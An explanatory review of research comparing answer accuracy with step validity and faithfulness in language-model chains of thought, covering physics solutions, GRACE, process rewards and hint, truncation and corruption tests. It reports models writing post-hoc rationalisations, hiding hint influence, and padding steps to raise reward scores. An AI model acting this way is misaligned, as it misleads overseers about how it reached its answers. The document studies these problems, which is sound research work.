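The physics solutions are a good place to see the two scores side by side, because the labels for answers and steps are separate and the models are recent. The physicists, the models and the lead author who settled their disputes ended up with these counts:

| | No false step | At least one false step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 | 154 |
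| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| Total | 130 | 107 | 237 |

Accuracy is 154 out of 237, or 65%. The share of solutions without a false step is 130 out of 237, or 55%.

A solution with no false steps can still be invalid, because annotators accepted plausible claims that lacked a justification. But if the question's premises are true, a chain in which every step strictly follows can't contain a false step. So if the labels are right, at most 55% of these solutions are strictly valid, and the share could be much lower.

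The annotation rules allowed for a wrong answer with no identifiable error, but no solution fell into that category. This isn't surprising, because the last step states the answer and is false if the answer is wrong.

By Yeadon and colleagues' count, only 2 of the 24 solutions in the top right cell lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the other 22, the answer either didn't depend on the error or came out the same despite it.

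In one of the two lucky solutions, the question asked which quantities in a model of a violin change when the player fits a mute, and whether the last of them, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The language model answered "down", but its argument was about an amplitude. The answer was still correct because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency too.

The other question asked how many values in a certain spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the values above zero come in exactly equal pairs. The pair in question is about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still right because both values are below 14.

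Both answers could be guessed, since one is a direction and the other is a small whole number. Yeadon and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, which is probably one reason they found so few solutions of this kind.

### How much luck is in an accuracy figure?

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, write the relation as a formula. Let α be the probability that a model's chain is valid, and ε the probability that a flawed chain reaches the right answer anyway. If valid chains always get the right answer,

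accuracy = α + ε(1 − α)

In the physics data, with "no false step" standing in for validity, α is 55% and ε is 24 out of 107, or 22%.

We can turn the formula round to estimate validity from accuracy:

α = (accuracy − ε) / (1 − ε)

The same accuracy can correspond to quite different values of α, the share of fully valid chains, depending on ε, the chance that a flawed chain still gets the right answer. If a model has 75% accuracy on true-or-false questions and its flawed chains are right half the time, α is only 50%. At the same accuracy with four options and blind guessing, ε is 25% and α is 67%. If the answer is a long number that nobody could guess, ε is close to 0 and α is close to 75%.

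The formula also shows when a right answer is weak evidence of good reasoning. Here ε is 20% throughout:

| Valid chains (α) | Accuracy | Right answers that come from a flawed chain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 2% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 10% | 28% | 64% |

Almost all of a model's right answers rest on valid chains when it is given problems that are easy for it. If it can rarely solve the problems, most of its right answers may be luck, even though a flawed chain is no more likely to reach the right answer than it is on easy problems.

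### GRACE

A higher figure for ε comes from reasoning about supplied texts. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) drew questions from four existing datasets. Two, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The other two, ReClor and LogiQA, contain logic questions from American admissions tests and Chinese civil service exams. Many exam questions ask about hypothetical facts that aren't in the passage, so the researchers kept only those answerable from the passage alone. That removed 65% of ReClor and 52% of LogiQA.

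Ten models wrote about 160,000 chains. Eight were open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models were prompted to reason only from the texts and to cite them.

A step passes if the texts directly support its claims or if the claims follow logically from the texts. Pham and colleagues call such a step "faithful", meaning faithful to the context. A step that states a fact from outside the texts fails, even if the fact is true. I'll call failing steps "unsupported".

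To sort the errors, the researchers had Qwen3.5-27B criticise steps in its own words. It objected to more than 30,000 steps. A program grouped the criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight types. Four are errors of inference: reversing a rule, misreading what an argument claims, breaking a stated constraint and claiming too much. For example, a model concluded that every advance in genetic research raises ethical dilemmas, when the passage said that almost all do. The other four are errors of grounding: adding unsupported claims, contradicting the text, mixing up people or places and overlooking evidence that is there. The researchers got the same eight types when they repeated the whole process with a Gemma model.

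Three language models then labelled every step. For 79.2% of the steps, all three agreed on whether the step was supported. The 6,915 chains in the training set come from those on which the models largely agreed, and the 437 chains in the test set, which contain 2,044 steps, come from those on which they disagreed.

Four people labelled the test set in two pairs, each pair taking its own share of the chains, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the type of error, much better than the alpha of 0.46 for logic in REVEAL. The GRACE annotators had a narrower task because everything they needed was in the texts, and they could first set aside chains that didn't suit the task. They could also see the correct answer, which may have made some errors harder to notice in chains that reached it.

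Between 44% and 49% of steps were unsupported on the Wikipedia questions, and about 30% on the exam questions. Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer (47.3% on the exam questions and 51.6% on the Wikipedia questions).

That number is the share of flawed chains that have right answers. The matching figure for the physics solutions is 22%; the 16% figure is the share of right answers that have flawed chains. Some differences between the two studies would make GRACE's figure higher. Some of GRACE's questions offer a short list of options, and a chain fails if it uses a true fact that the texts don't contain.

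How the researchers chose the test set matters even more. They ranked chains by how much the three model judges disagreed, because they wanted a test that would stay hard. A chain with a blatant error and a wrong answer would usually get three identical verdicts, so it was less likely to be selected. The 49.5% therefore describes disputed chains, and the rate for ordinary chains from the same models may well be lower.

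Pham and colleagues also report that some chains had a wrong answer even though every step was supported. The physics data had no such chains. One likely reason for them is that the models wrote their final answer on a separate line after the numbered steps. A model could write three supported steps and then choose the wrong option, and no step label would record the mistake. A chain-validity rate should therefore include the answer line as a step.

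### Four routes to a lucky answer

Invalid reasoning can most easily lead to a correct answer when a question has few plausible answers. Ye and colleagues give an example from their training data. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has a different weight. The question asks how many weighings on a balance it takes to find it. The model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. With 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, the scale would normally tip the same way whichever coin is counterfeit, so the model's deductions from this weighing have no basis. It still answered 2, which is correct, but most people would guess 2 or 3 without any reasoning.

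Errors can also cancel out, as they did in the die problem. This is unlikely when the answer is an exact number, but much less so when the answer is a count or a direction.

A third route is for the model to use a fact from memory. One GRACE question asks for the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The texts say that he began his career at IF Brommapojkarna. Qwen3.5-27B added that the club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, then named Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The fact about Bromma is true, but it isn't in the texts, so the step fails. A judge who allowed common knowledge might have passed it.

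The fourth is repair. A ReClor question gives the principle that you commit fraud if you tell a buyer an item is sound when you know it is defective. Wilton sold a bicycle and said that it worked, though he knew very little about its condition. The question asks what is wrong with calling this fraud. Qwen3-8B wrote in its first step that the case fits the principle. In the second, it corrected this by writing that Wilton hadn't known about the defect, and it chose the right option.

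All of these chains fail under the strict score, but they aren't equally bad for a reader. The repaired chain contains a good argument for its answer. The airport chain contains a true claim that the reader could look up. The coin solution gives no reason to believe its answer.

### Which proof score goes with accuracy?

In 2022, Saparov and He examined whether answer accuracy was a good proxy for reasoning quality. They ran 48 experiments on models in the GPT-3 family, each with 400 true-or-false puzzles. The puzzles varied in the number of inferences they needed, the order of the sentences, and whether the categories were real, false or invented.

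Across the experiments, answer accuracy agreed poorly with two of the four measures of proof accuracy described earlier: the strict one and the one that also accepts broadly valid steps. It agreed better with the two that let a model skip small steps, and best with the most lenient measure.

Skipped steps explain much of this. When the categories were real, InstructGPT could skip steps by using facts about cats and mammals from its training. It got the right answer, but its proof failed the strict measure.

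Saparov and He concluded that accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning, and also that the most lenient proof measure is the best one. The second conclusion relies on the first. If we choose a proof measure because it agrees best with accuracy, that agreement can't also show that accuracy measures reasoning well. The comparison also uses averages for whole experiments, so it doesn't show that the chains with right answers were the ones with good proofs. The result is best read as a finding that, for old models on simple puzzles, a score that penalizes skipped steps will diverge from accuracy.

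### Wider gaps, and proofs

Other studies report much wider gaps than the ten points in the physics data, but some of the difference comes from how they score the steps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LogiNumSynth*, generated puzzles that mix rules with arithmetic. One rule might be that if one person likes another, the second person's coldness is three times the first person's, minus 9. A program works out the answer and a reference chain. The researchers scored 29 models on their answers and their steps.

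On the easiest puzzles, the small model Llama 3.2 3B got 33.2% of the answers right but had a process score of only 4.1%. With three worked examples in the prompt, these figures fell to 27.8% and 1.6%. Llama 3.2 1B got 14.2% right with a process score of 0.07%.

The process score measures how well a model's steps match the reference chain and gives partial credit, so these figures are not chain-validity rates. Liu and colleagues also say that a different path counts as correct if it reaches the right answer. That rule should have raised the process score towards accuracy, but it didn't, so these small models may often have given an answer with no steps that the scoring program could recognise.

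VERICOT, the logic-solver system from the previous section, left an even bigger gap on the tax questions, which is just as hard to interpret.

For proofs, comparing the score with answer accuracy tells us almost nothing. If a problem says "prove that the sum is even", every attempt will end by stating that the sum is even. An answer key would mark them all correct, so ε would be 100% and accuracy would carry no information about the reasoning. The only useful score is one based on the steps, like the experts' labels in Hard2Verify.

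### Does throwing out invalid chains help?

If valid chains always have right answers, using a perfect judge to keep only the valid ones would raise accuracy, at least on the questions that still get an answer. When Ling and colleagues filtered chains for validity in 2023, with GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, accuracy fell slightly.

One study had a model write ten chains for each problem and judged every step by a majority of three votes. It discarded any chain with a failed step and took the most common answer among the remaining chains. On the task of joining the last letters of several words, accuracy was 92.98% without the filter and 92.60% with it.

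Their analysis of GSM8K shows why. For 91.6% of the problems, the right answer was more than two votes away from the most popular wrong one, so the filter was unlikely to change the result. In the other 8.4%, the chains divided almost evenly:

| Chains on close-vote problems | Share before filtering | Removed by the filter | Share of the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 49.4% | 46.2% | 46.9% |
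| Wrong answer | 50.6% | 40.6% | 53.1% |

The filter removed a larger fraction of the right-answer chains than of the wrong-answer ones, so the right answer's share of the vote fell. A filter can only help a vote like this if it removes a larger fraction of the wrong-answer chains.

Most of the right-answer chains that the filter removed did have faulty reasoning (76.3%), and most of those it kept had correct reasoning (78.0%). By our calculation, filtering raised the share of right-answer chains with sound reasoning from about 53% to 78%, but it also made the answers slightly less accurate.

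Some of the faults were minor. In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly subtracted to get 0.46 but cited only the statement about April, not the one about March. The filter rejected the chain, so the right answer lost a vote.

Even a perfect filter could lower accuracy over all questions. Suppose all ten chains for a problem are flawed, but six of them happen to reach the right answer. A majority vote gets the problem right. The filter removes all ten chains, so the system has to output "unknown". Someone who wants justified answers would prefer that, but it loses a point on the test.

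### Answers or steps as the training signal

Filtering does not change the model, but training can change what it writes. The question in training is whether to give feedback on the answers or on the steps.

Uesato and colleagues compared the two on GSM8K in 2022. For feedback on answers, they repeatedly trained the model on those of its own solutions that had the right answer. For feedback on steps, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people, or used a reward model trained on human step labels. The system wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model. The last column combines their two error rates:

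| Training, and method of choosing a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a bad step | Right answer and no bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer feedback, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Answer feedback, reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73% |
| Human solutions, reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% | 81% |
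| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on step scores | 12.9% | 3.8% | 84% |

The first two rows differ by about one point in accuracy but by about eight in the last column. Judged only by their answers, the two methods would seem nearly equivalent. The step figures are noisy because each comes from 200 solutions and the raters often disagreed. For the first row, the rate of bad steps among right answers was 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one objection was enough.

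The reward model in the fourth row was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet choosing solutions with it cut the rate of bad steps from 11.4% in the second row to 4.4%. Uesato and colleagues found that its scores agreed better with human labels for the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

### Step scores as a reward or as a filter

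Ye and colleagues studied modern reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. In theory, this could reinforce bad reasoning by rewarding chains of thought that reach the right answer by luck.

Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the right-answer solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, produced before it was trained on answers alone. In a similar audit after that training, the share fell to 8%.

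The earlier formula helps explain this. Over five sets of maths problems, the model's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 49.9%. If we combine those accuracies with the results of the two audits, the share of valid chains rises from about 17% to 46%, while ε stays at about 7%. This estimate is rough, because the audits covered different samples and Claude isn't a perfect judge. But it suggests that training on answers mostly taught the model to solve more problems with valid reasoning, and that flawed chains became no more likely to reach the right answer.

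The researchers then tried two ways of using a process reward model as well. The obvious one is to add the average step score to the reward. The other, which they call PROF, works like this:

1. The model writes more solutions to each problem than the training will use.
2. The process reward model scores the steps, and the program averages the scores for each solution.
3. The program separates solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones.
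4. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. Among the wrong answers, it keeps either those with the lowest scores or a random selection.
5. The model trains on what is left, with a reward that depends only on the final answer.

These are the average accuracies on the five sets of problems:

| Model | Answers only | Step scores added to the reward | Filter on right answers only | Filter on right and wrong answers |
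|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the step scores to the reward lowered accuracy for all three models. Solutions kept getting longer, and wordy, repetitive steps raised their average score. Such padding also makes an average less reliable as a measure of validity. Padding brings less benefit when the scores only decide which solutions to train on.

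The filter is fairly crude. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that dropping half at random would have removed. The flawed share of the remaining right answers would fall from 26% to about 18%. Claude found flaws in 6% of right answers from the model trained with the filter, and in 8% from the model trained without it. PROF has to generate and score extra solutions, but it still did better on the 7B model in a comparison using equal compute.

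Pham and colleagues got a different result when they did add step scores to the reward. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on the GRACE questions. One version got a reward for its answer, based on how many words it shared with the reference. The other also got a reward equal to the share of its steps that a small model, trained on GRACE's labels, considered supported. Afterwards, Qwen3.5-27B judged the steps:

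| Size of model | Supported steps before training | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.7% | 63.6% | 74.6% |
| 4B | 77.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| 8B | 78.3% | 76.1% | 79.1% |

For the smallest and largest models, training on answers alone made the answers better and the steps worse. With the step reward, the steps improved, and the answer scores were 0.4 to 3.3 points higher than with the answer reward alone. A second judge, Gemma-4-31B, showed the same pattern.

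The gain in answer scores is the more convincing result because it doesn't depend on a judge. Some of the small reward model's training labels came from Qwen3.5-27B and a close relative of the Gemma judge, so the trained models may have learned to write what those judges rate highly as well as how to reason from a text. The judges also aren't very reliable, with F1 scores of about 75 and 77 out of 100 for finding unsupported steps in the human-labelled test set.

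It isn't clear why the same idea helped in one study and hurt in the other. Pham and colleagues trained their reward model on the same kind of question as the main model, whereas Ye and colleagues used an existing reward model, which may have been less reliable on the unusual solutions that appear during training. Both studies used averages rather than rewarding a chain only when every step passed, so they show what happens when training raises something like the step-validity rate. Rewarding full chain validity could have a different effect.

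### Invalid examples that still help

One older experiment seems to show that validity hardly matters for accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave InstructGPT worked examples with deliberately invalid reasoning. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts with the sister's 10 extra chocolates, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6, also reaching 39.

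On 800 GSM8K problems, the model got 15.4% right when the examples had no reasoning, 39.5% with invalid reasoning and 48.5% with valid reasoning. The invalid examples raised accuracy nearly three quarters as much as the valid ones did.

But the invalid steps were in the prompt, not in the model's output. Wang and colleagues read the solutions the model wrote after seeing the invalid examples, and found that almost all those with right answers had valid steps. They think the model had already learned to reason during its original training, and that the examples mainly showed it what kind of text to write. The result is therefore compatible with a close link between valid chains and right answers.

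The nine-point difference between valid and invalid examples isn't trivial, but other faults in the examples lowered accuracy more. When Wang and colleagues put the parts of each example's reasoning in a random order, accuracy fell to 23.1%. When they replaced the reasoning with numbers and wording unrelated to the example's question, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no reasoning at all.

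## Does a fully valid chain show how the model reached its answer?

A fully valid chain does not by itself show how the model reached its answer. A validity judge reads the text of the chain, and a model can produce the same text whether it worked out the answer step by step or already had the answer before writing the chain.

### A good proof the model didn't need, and a bad one it followed

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical model that says yes to any question about prime numbers. If asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum, the model could write that the primes are 2 and 3, their product is 6 and their sum is 5, so the answer is yes. Every step is valid, but the model would have said yes whatever steps it wrote.

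Something similar may happen in real models. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. The model wrote that the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, in different hemispheres, so the river isn't further south. Given those locations, the argument is valid. When the researchers swapped the two names, the same facts implied that the answer was yes, but the model wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents and answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

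A judge who saw only the first chain would pass it, because nothing in it shows a leaning towards "no". Across 4,834 such pairs, the share showing this pattern ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that they haven't established the direction of causation. The wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may lead it to the answer.

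*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the opposite case. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its chain to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. The chain misstates the question and its last step doesn't follow (7.2% was closer to 6%), but the false figure did lead the model away from the right answer.

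### How researchers test for reliance

| Test | What the researchers do | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | Delete everything after a certain step and ask for the answer | The answer differs from the one given after the full chain |
| Inserting a mistake | Alter one step, then ask for the answer or let the model continue | The answer changes, or the model becomes less confident |
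| Removing a step | Delete one step and keep the rest | The answer changes |
| Planting a hint | Add a suggested answer to the question | The model switches to that answer and its chain mentions the hint |

The first three tests measure whether the chain affects the answer. The last measures whether the chain mentions an influence from outside it, which *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) treats as a different property. None of the four checks whether the original steps are valid. In the mistake test, a model gets credit for following a step that the researchers made false.

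Lanham and colleagues ran the first two tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On algebra problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did less than 10% of the time. How much the model relied on the chain had little to do with whether the chain improved its accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the model relied on its chains more there than on any other set except algebra.

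They also found that larger models relied on their chains less on most tasks. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* instead reports that larger models follow their steps more. Comparing models by size is difficult partly because a given test may be easy enough for a large model to answer without its chain.

### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, had 16 models write chains for up to six tasks, from film reviews to medical exam questions. They then showed each model the question again with one sentence of its chain missing, and repeated this for every sentence. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also showed the question with just one sentence at a time, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that bring back the original answer on their own. The overall score is

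necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a chain has six sentences, two of which change the answer when removed and one of which is enough by itself, it scores 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% | 0.345 |
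| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |

High reliance doesn't imply good reasoning. Nemotron-Ultra had a necessity of 89% on GSM8K but got only 43% of the answers right. On the medical questions, Claude got 93% right with a necessity of 1.7%.

Low necessity doesn't show that the chain had no effect on the answer, either. In the problem about Roger's tennis balls, if we delete the step in which 2 cans of 3 make 6, the input still contains the question and the line 5 + 6 = 11, so even a model that relies entirely on the text would answer 11.

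Basu and Chakraborty consider this objection and argue that a chain with k independent routes to the answer should have a necessity of at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would require an implausible 1,000 routes. But two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero if each suffices alone and they share no sentence, because deleting any one sentence leaves at least one route intact.

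Kimi's results also show the limits of testing single sentences. Kimi got 96% of the GSM8K problems right with a chain and 2% without one, so writing the chain clearly mattered, although almost no individual sentence did. Kimi could also have solved the problem again during the test, since the question was still available to it.

The measurements can also depend on how answers are extracted. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, the extraction program at first counted topic words mentioned in passing as answers. Correcting this raised Claude's accuracy from 27% to 86% and cut its necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

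### Corrupting a step

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure confidence, which can change even when the answer doesn't. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and ask for the answer. The margin M is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its highest raw score for a wrong one, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. The result is

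100 × (M with the intact chain − M with the corrupted chain) / |M with the intact chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the result is −50, which means the model became more confident after the researchers damaged its chain.

They tested three fairly small models on 100 examples per task. The tasks included GSM8K and PrOntoQA, a set of category puzzles that Saparov and He created.

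| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

All three models solved at least 99% of the puzzles with intact chains, so accuracy did not reveal these differences. Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative result as a sign that its chains rationalise answers it has already computed.

The test changes two things at once, though, so confidence may fall because of the mistake or because the later steps are missing. If it doesn't fall, the earlier steps may have been enough. An "intact" chain isn't necessarily valid, either. In the paper's sample puzzle, the chain concludes that Sam is a gorpus and therefore not a wumpus, but the puzzle has no rule that a gorpus can't be a wumpus.

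Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also corrupt a step and delete everything after it, but they let the model continue writing from there. Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

The same model, on the same set of maths problems, appears fairly dependent on its chain in Ye and colleagues' test and almost independent of it in Jia and Mu's. This is probably because Ye and colleagues demand an answer at once, which leaves the model no room for the remaining calculations, while Jia and Mu let it redo them. Jia and Mu call it a "silent bypass" when the model ignores the false step and reaches the right answer, but the model may still need the new steps it writes after that point.

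Their better evidence is that Gemma followed errors more often on harder questions. When they altered numbers in both tasks, it followed the error 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K. If that holds more widely, a valid chain is the weakest evidence of how the model reached its answer when the question is easy, and models produce most of their valid chains on easy questions.

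### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Du and colleagues measured which steps in maths solutions affected the model's answer. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability of the model's original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In solutions by a small Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps qualified. They then used language models as judges to find those steps by reading the text. The best judge without special training scored about one-ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the labels. Training the judges helped much more on solutions with wrong answers than on those with right answers.

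A step can be a necessary premise in a proof and still have no measurable effect under this test. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a long expression of true and false values. One step works out a part of the expression that the final answer needs. If the model would reliably have worked out that part anyway, writing it down at that point doesn't change the probability of the right answer.

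Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the two kinds of dependence directly. For each step, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps that supports it. They then measure how much those premises help the model predict the step, and how much the rest of the earlier text adds. Summed over the chain, the measure of unfaithfulness is

dependence on other earlier text / total dependence on earlier text

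For example, if the premises account for 6 units of dependence and the other text adds 2, the mismatch is 2 out of 8, or 25%. Across mathematical problems and questions that require combining facts, this mismatch was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

### A system that has to use its steps

There is one good argument for treating validity and causal faithfulness as the same thing, but it applies only to systems designed like the one by Creswell and Shanahan in the first section. In full, it works like this:

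1. A selection model reads the question, the supplied statements and any earlier inferences. It names the statements to use by their labels, such as "sentence 3", and a program copies them in. The model therefore can't invent a fact at this stage.
2. An inference model sees only the selected statements and writes a conclusion, which the program adds to the context.
3. A third model, the halter, reads the question and the latest conclusion and decides whether they are enough for an answer. If not, the process returns to the first stage. After a set number of rounds, the system answers "Unknown".
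4. If they are enough, the halter picks an answer. For multiple-choice questions, it now sees only the conclusion and the answer choices.

In one example, the question is what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The system first combines two statements to infer that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. It adds the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and infers that more runways usually mean less congestion. The halter then chooses "increasing the number of runways at the airport".

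The answer depends on the written steps even when an inference is bad. If the inference model had output the statement that more runways increase congestion, the halter would have had to use that statement instead.

Validity also requires the assumption that every inference is correct, which Creswell and Shanahan state but say they can't guarantee. Hiding the question from the inference model makes it harder for that model to jump to the answer, but the model can still draw a bad conclusion from good premises. If the assumption holds, the steps both form a valid argument and show how the system reached its answer.

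Other influences can still affect the answer. The selection model and the model that ranks candidate steps both receive the question, so either could favour premises that lead to an answer it was already biased towards. The halter's choice could depend partly on which answer looks most plausible. Even when Creswell and Shanahan gave the halter reference proofs for the science questions, it chose the right answer only 88.8% of the time. The steps also don't show what happens inside each model while it selects or infers.

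A model writing an ordinary chain of thought produces every word, including the answer, with access to the question and everything written so far. It can use the steps, go straight from the question to the answer, recall the answer from training, or combine these. Checking that every step follows doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

### Are chains explanations at all?

Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to interpret models. They argue that chains are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. In their view, a chain can be coherent but entirely made up, or flawed but still reflect what the model did. They also point out that checking each step for consistency won't catch a model that chooses its answer first and fills in the reasoning afterwards.

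In one of their examples, a model gives the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 to work out the perimeter without mentioning the change. A strict validity judge would fail the chain at the 16. But the 13 can't have come from the written calculation, so an unexplained recovery like this can show that the model did some of the work without writing it down. A chain without such a slip gives no evidence either way.

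Barez and colleagues define a faithful chain as one that is both correct reasoning and an accurate account of the model's decision, so an exact record of a model's bad reasoning counts as unfaithful. Other papers also combine validity with faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts both after-the-fact reasoning and broken chains as unfaithful, and Cui and colleagues call a chain "faithful" when all its steps pass their logic checks. GRACE, by contrast, separates faithfulness to the supplied texts from faithfulness to the model's process.

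Barez and colleagues also describe a view they don't share, that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model got its answer. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it with textbook medicine, and a doctor could still check the justification. For that doctor, validity and true premises matter more than causal faithfulness. But a valid justification could mislead someone investigating whether the model is biased against certain patients.

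In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the case against chains as explanations relies too heavily on hint tests. They see a chain as a compressed account, which can leave out an influence and still describe part of the real process. They first reproduced the usual hint-test result. When they added a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", or a less obvious hint, small models sometimes switched answers, and in at least 80% of those cases the chain didn't mention the hint.

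They then tested those supposedly unfaithful chains in other ways. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. So some chains that did not mention the hint still affected the answer.

A further experiment separates the two routes by which a hint can act. The researchers take one chain written with the hint and one written without it, and measure the probability of the hinted answer when they swap them:

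- Direct effect: add the hint to the question but keep the original chain.
- Indirect effect: leave the hint out of the question but use the chain written under its influence.

Suppose the probability of the hinted answer starts at 10%. If adding the hint alone raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If swapping in the other chain raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. This is good evidence that those chains helped determine the models' answers.

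Zaman and Srivastava's sampling experiment is less convincing. They drew many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For one small Gemma model with the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% at k = 16. But if each chain independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the result would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, and a user normally reads only one chain. The language model that looked for mentions was also unreliable, with a precision of 36%, and a single false positive among the 16 chains counts as a success. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the figure barely rose for the less obvious hints, which suggests that the increase isn't due to chance alone.

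If they are right, leaving out an influence doesn't make a chain irrelevant to the answer. It doesn't make any step invalid either, so hint tests and validity checks can easily give different results. A model that writes "the professor thinks it's B, so the answer is B" passes the hint test but fails a strict validity check, because professors can be wrong. If the professor happens to be right, a model swayed by the hint can write a flawless proof of B that never mentions it, which passes the validity check but fails the hint test.
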